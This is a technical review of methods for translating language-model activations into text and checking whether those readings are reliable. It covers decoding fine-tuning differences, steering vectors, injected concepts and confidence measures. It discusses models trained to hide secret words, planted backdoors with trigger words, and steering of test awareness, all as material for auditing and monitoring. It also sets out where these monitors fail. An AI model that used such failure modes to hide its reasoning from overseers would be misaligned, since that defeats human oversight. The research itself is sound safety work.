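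In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly. By December 2026, some of Anthropic's production monitors were built on tools that translate activations into text, but the interpretability team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

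## Vectors that no text produced

In nearly all tests so far, the vector came from a model processing a text, so researchers could check the decoder's description against that text. Researchers also make vectors by subtracting or averaging activations, training a vector directly, or editing a description and turning it back into an activation. No passage corresponds to such a vector, so they can check a description of it only against how they made the vector and what it does inside a model.

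### Differences between two models

To study what fine-tuning changed, researchers use the difference between the two models' activations on the same prompt $x$:

$$\Delta(x) = h_{\text{ft}}(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)$$

Activations from the same layer of a model share a component $\mu$. Subtracting the original model's activation, $h_{\text{orig}}=\mu+c_{\text{orig}}$, from the fine-tuned model's, $h_{\text{ft}}=\mu+c_{\text{ft}}$, cancels $\mu$ and leaves $\Delta = c_{\text{ft}}-c_{\text{orig}}$. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* gives this cancellation as the reason difference vectors are probably out-of-distribution for NLAs. The difference can also be small before it is rescaled for injection. In models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, the median squared distance between the two activations on neutral prompts was 9% to 18% of the usual variance between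 prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on activation differences between models before and after fine-tuning, a kind of input the oracles had never trained on. The fine-tuned models had learned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports from data that was half ordinary chat. An auditing agent read the oracle's description and guessed what the fine-tuning was for. The researchers compared the oracles with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a method built for this task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) explains that the difference on the first few tokens of random text often carries a signal of the fine-tuning. ADL reads that difference with the logit lens and patching. It also adds the difference to the model's activations, so that the model writes text resembling its fine-tuning data.

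Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the domain, such as risky finance, and a higher grade required it to notice that the model was misaligned. Because their training included ordinary chat, most of these models misbehaved only in the narrow domain. Karvonen and colleagues are therefore unsure whether any method could have scored above 2, and the tie may reflect that limit. Still, the oracle needed one fixed question, while ADL needed about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength.

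A later comparison in *Verbalizing Activation Differences* used fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B and the same kinds of bad advice. Grades ran from 1 to 5, and each is an average of five runs:

| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Agent that can only question the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
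| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The oracle's average depends heavily on the financial model. On medical advice, the oracle barely beat an agent that was given no activations. With only three models, the ranking of the methods could easily change.

The NLA's errors were easy to miss. Its descriptions usually opened with a genre, as in "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and mentioned the fine-tuning domain only in passing. A difference between two models has no genre, but the NLA was trained on summaries of passages, so it described the difference as if it were a passage. The agent then mistook the recurring genre labels for the main finding.

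Further training on differences considerably improved one of two NLAs. The training used six models with secret words and a larger set of word analogies, and it kept the reconstruction reward but added a bonus whenever a description contained the right word. On seven models whose secret words were not used in training, the Qwen2.5-7B NLA named the secret word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%, and mostly named the other models' words less than 2% of the time. The vectors were of the same kind before and after, so the original NLA must have been leaving out information that it could have learned to read. The Gemma-3-12B NLA improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and it still almost never named the words that it had almost never named before.

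### Steering vectors and dictionary directions

Researchers usually make a steering vector by averaging activations on texts that express a concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. They can also train one to shift the model's behaviour. A third kind of direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates any activation as a sum of a few of them. People normally interpret a feature by searching a large body of text for the passages that activate it most.

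De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write such passages instead. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). It receives a direction $v$ and writes a text $x$, and its score is

$$s(v,x)=\max_t \cos\big(v,\,h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the target model's activation at token $t$ of the new text. A score of 1 would mean that at some token the target model's activation points exactly along $v$.

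The MAEM started as a copy of its target model, Qwen3.6-27B. It first trained on eight million direction-text pairs. Half of the directions were activations, paired with the text that had produced them, and half were dictionary directions, paired with passages that strongly activate them. Reinforcement learning then used the score as the reward, measured over the last 16 tokens, with a small penalty for length. The reward comes from the frozen target model, not from a learned reconstructor as in an NLA. Anyone can repeat the measurement by running the text through the target model once.

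De Schamphelaere and colleagues first tested the MAEM on ordinary activations, subtracting the mean activation from both vectors before taking the cosine. For 400 activations from the ends of passages, one MAEM text scored 0.80 on average and the best of 64 scored 0.87. The best match in a 10-million-token corpus scored 0.60, and NLA descriptions scored 0.64 to 0.74, depending on how many the researchers sampled. In a second test, on 486 activations from random positions, one MAEM text scored 0.76 and the best of 64 scored 0.85. For random directions, the MAEM scored only 0.05, so a reader who computed the cosine would see that the text did not match.

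The comparison with NLAs is uneven because an NLA is trained to describe a passage rather than imitate it. A description of a recipe needn't put the target model in the same state as the recipe itself. The MAEM's texts also read well. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, gave them slightly higher probabilities than the original passages. Methods that search for a string one token at a time scored about 0.4 and produced run-together fragments of several languages.

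The MAEM never trained on steering vectors. For these, a judge read eight texts and picked the concept from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Texts shown to the judge | 334 concepts (averaged vectors) | 119 behaviours (trained vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Closest passages in the corpus | 61.4% | 51.3% |
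| MAEM examples for a different vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The last row makes it very unlikely that the judge was choosing by general plausibility. Both decoders evidently recover the main concept from vectors unlike their training data, at least for concepts about ordinary text. For mathematical concepts, accuracy was 42% for the MAEM and 50% for the NLA.

However, a multiple-choice test can't detect invented details. One NLA description of a vector built from imperative phrases and calls to action referred to "Dostoevsky and crypto imagery", but the judge still picked the right concept. Unless the texts behind the vector mentioned Dostoevsky, the verbalizer invented the reference, and a reader with only the vector would have no passage to check it against.

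Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to describe activations after adding a steering vector that pushed Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from representing its situation as a test. On all six evaluations they tried, descriptions mentioned testing more often after steering towards that representation and less often after steering away from it, even on evaluations where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions therefore change in the right direction when the activations change, but this doesn't establish that any single description is accurate.

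The researchers tested the MAEM on 512 feature directions from a dictionary it had not trained on. The best of eight texts for each direction activated the feature in 89% of cases, and in 31% of cases it did so more strongly than anything in the corpus. Most failures involved rare features, and the success rate for the rarest quarter was 62%.

The MAEM also did poorly on features that depend on a position in a structure. In a larger sample, it failed on 38% of features tied to a template and 25% tied to a list or table, but only 1.6% of those tied to a topic. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried training it on the features it had missed, but this made it worse overall. They suspect that a single direction doesn't determine the context in which such a feature occurs. If so, NLAs and oracles should do poorly on the same features.

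In these cases the MAEM wrote what the researchers call "coherent text about something adjacent". A reader would see nothing wrong with the text, but running it through the target model shows the failure immediately, because the feature stays inactive.

### What a high cosine leaves unproved

A text can reach a cosine of 0.8 or 0.87 and still name the wrong person. Suppose a direction consists of 0.9 units of topic and 0.44 units of a particular name, at right angles to each other, so that its length is about 1. If a text's activation has the same topic component but a different name, at right angles to both the topic and the first name, its cosine with the direction is about $0.9\times0.9 = 0.81$.

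One of the MAEM's answers has this pattern. The target model had read a prompt that asked about the ocean on the coast of the country most famous for Carnival but didn't name Brazil. The MAEM kept the form of the question but wrote about Jamaica in seven of eight texts, while the NLA named Brazil in all eight descriptions. In prompts like this, the unstated link is the fact an investigator would want. At least one of eight NLA descriptions contained the link for 82% of 92 such prompts, compared with 50% for the MAEM, even though the MAEM had the higher cosine.

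The score also depends on a single token. For a prompt about the capital of the largest island nation, the MAEM correctly named Indonesia in seven of eight texts. The cosine peaked between 0.36 and 0.42 at the final word "at" and was near zero at "Indonesia". The NLA's descriptions pointed to Australia or New Zealand, but their peaks were similar, from 0.24 to 0.45. Both decoders had reproduced the end of the question, and the cosine did not distinguish the right country from the wrong ones.

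Text can also describe a vector correctly when its cosine with the vector is no better than chance. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 32 backdoors in the target model, each of which makes it write certain words after a trigger. "Norway", for example, leads to "rage, hate, destroy". Each backdoor adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream. When the MAEM received that direction, 85% of its texts contained one of the planted words. On the 16 backdoors with cosine comparisons, the best of its texts averaged 0.066, about the same as the best corpus match for a random direction (0.065). Corpus search reached a slightly higher cosine, 0.088, but only 2% of the passages it found contained a planted word.

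The 85% is an upper bound, because the researchers tried each direction with both signs and kept the better result. The same texts almost never contained another backdoor's words, so the MAEM was clearly decoding the direction. Such a direction probably lies far from any activation that text can produce. If so, no text can score highly, however well it captures the direction's content.

Even a text that strongly activates a direction is only one example of what activates it. When another language model described features from MAEM texts, its descriptions matched 38% of the corpus passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions written from corpus passages. The MAEM tends to write eight versions of the same thing, so its texts can make a feature look narrower than it is.

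### Concepts injected into a running model

Some researchers do without a separate decoder and ask the target model itself about a vector they have added. They choose a concept $c$, such as "bread", and compute

$$v_c = h(\text{“Tell me about } c\text{”}) - \bar h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation for a set of other words and $\alpha$ is the strength. They add the vector as the model works and ask whether it detects an injected thought, and if so, what the thought is about. No text corresponds to the altered activation, but the researchers know the right answer.

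In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lindsey found that Claude models can sometimes report the injection and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but even the strongest model succeeded in only about 20% of trials. The false-alarm rate matters as much, since a model that often claimed to detect thoughts would sometimes be right by luck. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Most of their experiments use Gemma-3-27B and 500 concepts.

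The control trials contain no injection, though, so a zero false-alarm rate doesn't rule out that the injection itself makes the model more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 40 combinations of layer and strength. Injection raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No" when the question was about an injected thought, but also when it was a question such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The general shift towards "Yes" explained the whole effect. Much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4, may not have this problem, according to the paper.

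A bias towards "Yes" can't help a model say where the injection happened. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to identify at which of ten positions the researchers had injected a concept's vector. All three were more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept word at a position instead of injecting its vector, so the models weren't just looking for an odd word.

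Asking a model to name the injected concept has a different confound, because a steering vector for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects anything. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by injecting the concept only while the model processes earlier text and stopping before it writes an answer. The study's Qwen2.5 model could still detect the injection.

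Larger open models seem to detect injections more reliably than they identify them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could report that something was unusual but often named the wrong concept. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete things, which suggests that the language prior was filling in a likely concept.

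These wrong guesses are fluent, but high injection strengths and late layers often produced garbled or off-topic answers, which the researchers excluded when they calculated detection rates. A verbalizer rarely breaks down in this way, probably because injection affects only the placeholder and fixes the vector's length. In these experiments, the researchers kept adding the vector at every later token, including those of the answer, and could choose any strength. Garbled or off-topic text is therefore a useful warning in introspection experiments, but its absence from a verbalizer's output is not reassuring.

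### Activations rebuilt from edited descriptions

A researcher can also edit an NLA's description and pass it through the reconstructor to get an activation that the target model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test whether a description had captured a plan the model made. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it normally rhymed this with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

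The researchers changed every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference $\Delta$ to the original activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \hat h_{\text{edit}} - \hat h_{\text{orig}}$$

Subtracting is useful because the reconstructor is imperfect. If it makes the same error on both versions, the error cancels.

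At steering strengths of $\alpha=0.5$ and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added a note that the humour was intentional. The edit removed the original rhyme but didn't give the model a coherent new plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or survive reconstruction only in part.

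Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The reconstructor can therefore produce a usable activation from edited text, at least at the right layer.

The edited description in the rabbit experiment contains the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token in the system prompt and built a steering vector from the change. With this vector, the model chose odd numbers much more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still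 a number.

This is good evidence that the mention of a reward reflected something the model used. However, it comes from one artificial prompt, and the original behaviour depended on small details of that prompt. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. A successful edit also doesn't show that the rest of the description is accurate. The rabbit description also mentioned painting in a white jacket, which was nowhere in the prompt.

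### Sums of activations and points between sentences

Researchers have long done arithmetic on word vectors, with "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen". *Verbalizing Activation Differences* tried the same with activations, giving NLAs about 30,000 combinations of the form $h_2+h_3-h_1$. When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted word. The NLAs still named the fourth word 77% to 82% of the time in cases where descriptions of the third word's activation alone never mentioned it, so they were not just naming an association with the third word.

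These sums may be easier for an NLA than differences between models are. In the earlier notation,

$$h_2+h_3-h_1 = \mu + c_2 + c_3 - c_1$$

so the sum keeps one copy of the component that all activations have in common. It looks more like a real activation than a difference does. Even so, the result depended on the token. When the activations came from the token that marks the assistant's role, none of the four NLAs named any of the words.

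Decoders of whole sentences ran into unfamiliar vectors much earlier. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, encoded two sentences as vectors and decoded points on the line between them. An ordinary autoencoder often produced ungrammatical text there, because it had only learned to decode the exact points where its training sentences lay. The space between them was empty. They compared it with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each sentence as a small cloud of points and trains to maximise

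$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the sentence, $z$ is a vector from its cloud $q(z\mid x)$, and $p(z)$ is a standard distribution that is the same for every sentence. The first term rewards recovering the sentence. The second pulls the clouds towards $p(z)$, which leaves fewer gaps between them.

Points between sentences then decoded to grammatical text, but the fix caused a less visible failure. If the decoder can predict each word well enough from the words before it, training can reduce the second term to zero by giving every sentence the same cloud. The vector then carries no information, and the decoder writes fluent sentences unrelated to it. Bowman and colleagues countered this by hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder, which forced it to use the vector.

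Embedding inversion recovers text from the vectors that search engines store. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. The system guesses a text, encodes it, compares the resulting vector with the target and revises the guess. As with the MAEM, a reader can check the text by comparing its vector with the target. If no text produced the target vector, the revisions may never yield a text whose vector is close to it.

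Models that predict sentence vectors routinely create unfamiliar ones. Meta's *Large Concept Models* (2024) describes models that predict the SONAR vector of the next sentence, which a decoder then turns into words. If two next sentences are equally likely, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the prediction with the smallest average squared error is (0.5, 0.5), which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. Meta's researchers got better results with diffusion, which starts from noise and gradually turns it into one plausible vector instead of an average. They also found that adding slight noise to a vector could change what the decoder wrote, and that training the decoder on noisy vectors made it more robust.

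Later work addresses the same weakness in other parts of the system. *SONAR-LLM* passes each predicted vector through the frozen decoder during training and scores the resulting words, so the predictor learns to produce vectors that the decoder can handle. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) packs several tokens into one vector and adds noise while training the autoencoder, so that nearby vectors decode to the same tokens. This robustness helps when a prediction narrowly misses the right vector, but when the prediction lands near the vector of a different sentence, it also makes the decoder write that sentence cleanly, with no sign of the error in the text.

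## Detecting an unreliable reading from the vector or from the answer

Decoded text often shows no sign of an error, so researchers use other tests to detect one. Some examine the vector before decoding. Others examine the decoder's answer, usually along with the probabilities the decoder assigned to it.

### Measuring how unusual a vector is

The simplest test compares the vector's length with the lengths of the activations the decoder trained on. It must be run before injection, because oracles and NLAs both discard the length. It would detect the very long activations that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces, but not a vector of normal length that points in an unusual direction. A nearest-neighbour test could detect such a vector by measuring its distance to, say, the tenth-closest activation in a large sample of the training data.

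Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and ordinary distance ignores this. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for it. If $\mu$ is the mean of the reference activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the squared distance of a vector $h$ is

$$d^2(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

Suppose each activation vector has only two components, which average zero and vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. The vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have length 10, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean are $10^2/100 = 1$ and $10^2/1 = 100$. The first is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, while the second is ten standard deviations away.

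*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls Mahalanobis distance a mature tool for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It cites a benchmark of seven kinds of language model failure, on which this distance was the strongest baseline overall. The result is encouraging but indirect evidence that the distance could predict when a verbalizer will confabulate, which is a different task from detecting those failures.

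The distance is less sensitive when vectors have thousands of numbers. If activations with 4,096 numbers followed a normal distribution, their squared distances would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A vector that was ten standard deviations out in one direction would add only about 100 to its squared distance, so ordinary variation could easily hide it.

Averaging several activations before measuring the distance can also hide differences between texts. Suppose one text produces the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another produces (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both pairs average to zero, so both texts get the same distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses a similar toy example to show why distances between averages can miss unfamiliar text. An oracle that receives ten activations therefore needs a separate test for each one.

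A learned density model makes fewer assumptions about how activations are distributed. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion activations from Llama models. The network $\hat u$ receives an activation $h$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $t$, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the activation. Its average error on one activation is

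$$L(h)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \hat u\big((1-t)h+t\epsilon,\;t\big)-(\epsilon-h)\big\rVert^2$$

The network should predict well for activations like those it trained on, so a high prediction error could mark a vector as unfamiliar, though Luo and colleagues did not test this. They used the network to repair steered activations by adding noise and then removing it. This made the target model's text more fluent for the same steering effect, so the network has learned something about what natural activations look like. But repairing a vector before decoding it would only make the vector look familiar, without adding information it lacked.

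In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used simple checks of this kind. They edited the activations of Gemma-3-27B to find where the model stores its confidence in an answer. To check whether the edits merely disrupted the model, they compared the edited activations with the originals by cosine similarity and length, then compared these changes with the natural differences across 3,000 trials.

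The edited activations had 0.91 to 1.10 times the original length, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.998 or 0.999 for weak steering, but fell to between 0.992 and 0.995 for stronger steering, below the 5th percentile of natural variation (0.997 or 0.998). The paper nevertheless describes these cosines as well within the natural range. A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of about 7 degrees, while 95% of natural pairs at the same position differ by less than 4 degrees. The study's conclusion doesn't depend on this check alone, because similar edits at the next token moved the activations just as far and had no effect on confidence.

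The natural cosines are so close to 1 because all activations at that position share a large component. Subtracting the mean first would make the comparison more sensitive. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this when they scored texts against activations.

### Ordinary-looking vectors and misleading scores

All of these tests measure how similar a vector is to other vectors, but a vector that resembles the training data may still not contain the answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B on activations from the same three depths that Karvonen and colleagues used. When they compared layers on the secret-word task, the oracle was right 6% of the time at 50% depth, barely above the 5% expected from guessing, and 41% of the time at 75% depth.

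The oracle could read the word only between about layers 37 and 58 of 64, which excludes the 50% layer, layer 32. A distance test fitted to activations from layer 32 would probably have passed most of these vectors. The best depth also differs between models. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle did best between about 24% and 50% depth, and its accuracy dropped in the second half of the model. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracles for Qwen3-8B did best at 62% depth on a broader set of tasks.

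Density scores can also rate an unusual vector as likely. In the example with 4,096 numbers, the density is highest at the mean, where the squared distance is 0, but nearly all activations have a squared distance close to 4,096. The mean is unlike any real activation and carries no information about a particular text, yet a test that flags only large distances would miss it.

Real data can produce a similar reversal. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers per text to summarise how the internal vectors of a small Qwen model change from layer to layer. A distance score fitted to normal texts was supposed to rank hateful texts as more unusual. Its AUROC was 0.444, slightly worse than guessing, even though a classifier trained with labels on the same nine numbers reached 0.644.

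The centre of the hateful texts was further from the reference point than the centre of the normal texts, but the hateful texts were more tightly clustered. A group's mean squared distance from the reference point is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance. Suppose, in one dimension, that normal texts are centred on 0 with a variance of 4, so their mean squared distance from 0 is 4. If the unfamiliar texts are centred on 1 with a variance of 1, their mean squared distance is $1 + 1 = 2$, so by this measure they appear more normal than the normal texts.

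The reversal depends on the data, since the same score ranked spam messages correctly, with an AUROC of 0.742. When Saghir gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545 for hateful texts but fell to 0.636 for spam. This adjustment also requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar, so it can't serve as a fix. Saghir notes that in 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues reported higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images.

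A detector can also score well because it picks up differences in text length. Another distance measure detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. Someone who tests a detector on long agent transcripts and short web passages should therefore check that it detects more than length.

### Five measures of an oracle's confidence

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp studied the answers instead of the vectors, comparing five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, where the right answer is known. Their four oracles read Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. They collected 6,000 answers for each combination of method and oracle, using 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question.

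The first measure, token probability, is the product of the probabilities that the oracle gives to the tokens of its answer. For the second, agreement, the oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. For stated confidence, the researchers ask the oracle to rate its answer from 0 to 100. For the fixed-label method, they ask the same question but measure the oracle's probability for each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". For forced choice, they measure the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words instead of having it write an answer, and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.

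Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether such a confidence matches accuracy. The answers are sorted by confidence into ten bins of equal width, and

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b-c_b\rvert$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers, and bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with accuracy $a_b$ and average confidence $c_b$. If an oracle gave every answer a confidence of 100% and was right 22% of the time, its error would be 0.78. An oracle that always reported 22% would have an error of 0, but a reader couldn't use that number to pick out the right answers. AUROC measures this second ability, with the confidence used to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

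| Method | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. Agreement was measured at the standard sampling temperature of 1 (a higher temperature makes the samples more varied). Forced choice had the best AUROC on every oracle, and the stated number had the worst AUROC and calibration.

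In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the stated confidence of the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was 100% for both the correct answer and the wrong one. Confidence measured by agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. This oracle's stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for correct ones.

The fixed labels recover some of the signal missing from the stated number. The most likely label was "very high" on almost every question, so the label alone would not help a reader distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. But the probability of that label was usually higher for correct answers. Chat models' tendency to express high confidence seems to determine which label the oracle writes without removing these differences in probability.

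Stated confidence can be more reliable in ordinary question answering. On trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.7 for the confidence that Gemma-3-27B states in its own answers, compared with 0.53 for the oracle that reads the same model. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.956 and 0.937 from two model families on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Oracle training may have weakened the models' ability to judge their answers, or answers about an injected vector may be harder to judge than answers about trivia. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

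Agreement between repeated answers works much better than the stated number, but it depends on the temperature. For Gemma-2-9B, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.04 at 1.75, although accuracy barely changed. At 0.3, the oracle repeated its answer on almost every question, whether or not it was right. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across the oracles. An auditor who knows the secret words of a few models can choose the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy, and five known words were enough. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty.

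Bauer and colleagues filtered their oracle's answers by agreement among samples. Without the filter, the oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Out of 100 questions, the filter would keep about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, and would discard about 28 correct ones.

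Varying the injection strength can also help detect an unreliable reading, since a well-supported answer should stay the same under small changes. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp injected the same activations at five strengths, from half to one and a half times the usual level, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. This gave a useful signal on three oracles, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.76, but none on Gemma-2-9B. Because five strengths allow only five levels of confidence, the measure works better as a rough stability check than as a probability.

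### What forced choice adds and what it assumes

Forced choice improves the answers as well as the confidence. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.50, "password" 0.30, "blue" 0.10 and "green" 0.02, and "blue" is correct. In free text it will most likely write "secret". If the only candidates are "blue" and "green", the confidence in "blue" becomes $0.10/0.12$, or 83%. The activation already made "blue" more likely than "green", but most of the probability was on generic words. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp use the existing term for this effect, surface form competition.

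The error analysis supports this explanation. When a wrong free-text answer named none of the 20 words, forced choice still picked the right one 32% to 48% of the time. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, forced choice identified it 23% to 30% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. So a wrong free-text answer doesn't prove that the oracle failed to read the activation. The most confident half of the forced-choice answers was right at least 90% of the time for every oracle.

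However, the method needs the right answer to be on the list, as it always was in this experiment. Rescaling also hides how small the original probabilities were. If "blue" has a probability of 0.001 and each of 19 other candidates has 0.00001, forced choice gives "blue" 84%, even though the oracle assigned almost all its probability to words outside the list. The same could happen when the activation is uninformative and the language prior favours one candidate. An auditor could guard against this by checking the total probability of the list and by running the same list on models known not to have the secret.

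Auditors looking for an unknown goal have neither candidates nor known examples. They can still use token probability or agreement to check the most confident answers first. On every oracle, both measures ranked a correct answer above a wrong one at least two-thirds of the time. Confidence was also usually lower for wrong answers that copied a word from the target model's prompt, the kind of error text inversion would produce on this task.

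### Recognising the activation and checking a claim

An NLA's description contains many claims, so there is no single answer to score or vote on. One check is to pass the description through the reconstructor and measure the cosine similarity between its output and the original activation. Denamganaï tested how much this check can reveal, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and real chat conversations.

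The first test compared each activation's own description with descriptions of activations from eight other conversations. The correct description had the highest cosine in all 40 cases. In the second test, another language model altered one claim in the description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than the altered versions only 60.2% of the time. This result covers the 35 conversations with usable alterations, and its 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73% includes the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï calls the first ability identification and the second discrimination.

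The geometry explains much of the difference. The reconstruction of an original description was already about 22 degrees away from the activation. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. For small angles, the new error is therefore about

$$\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}\approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

The measured increase in error for a single false claim was also 0.06 degrees, while a description of a different conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim. The cosine mainly reflects how much of the wording has changed, so a threshold strict enough to detect a single false claim would also reject many accurate rewordings.

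The verbalizer and reconstructor might also have developed a private code, in which case an outside model's edits could have disrupted the reconstruction. Denamganaï tested this by having an outside model reword whole descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. A private code is thus unlikely to explain the result, although about one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than 25% of that distance.

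The 60.2% may understate what the reconstructor can do. The test treats the NLA's own description as true, but Lek and colleagues found that the source text supported few of the claims from a released NLA for the same model. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it over another false claim. A small classifier that Denamganaï trained on the reconstructor's output separated original descriptions from versions with superficial changes with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the cosine. The output may therefore contain information that the cosine doesn't use, but Denamganaï has not tried the classifier on the single false claims.

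These tests cover only claims about the conversation, not about the model's plans or intentions. In both tests, the reconstructor also had the true activation and a rival description to compare. An overseer normally has only one description and has to decide whether to believe it using a threshold that works for every conversation.

### Thresholds after a shift, and samples that share a mistake

Someone has to choose that threshold using cases with known answers, and it may not suit the cases that matter. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested a mild version of this problem. They fitted a correction to the confidence scores on half of their data and measured calibration on the rest. When they split the answers at random, the correction reduced the ECE of token probability on Qwen3-8B from 0.26 to 0.02. When they fitted it on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, ECE fell only from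 0.17 to 0.13. For agreement, the correction raised ECE on the new words from 0.06 to 0.09.

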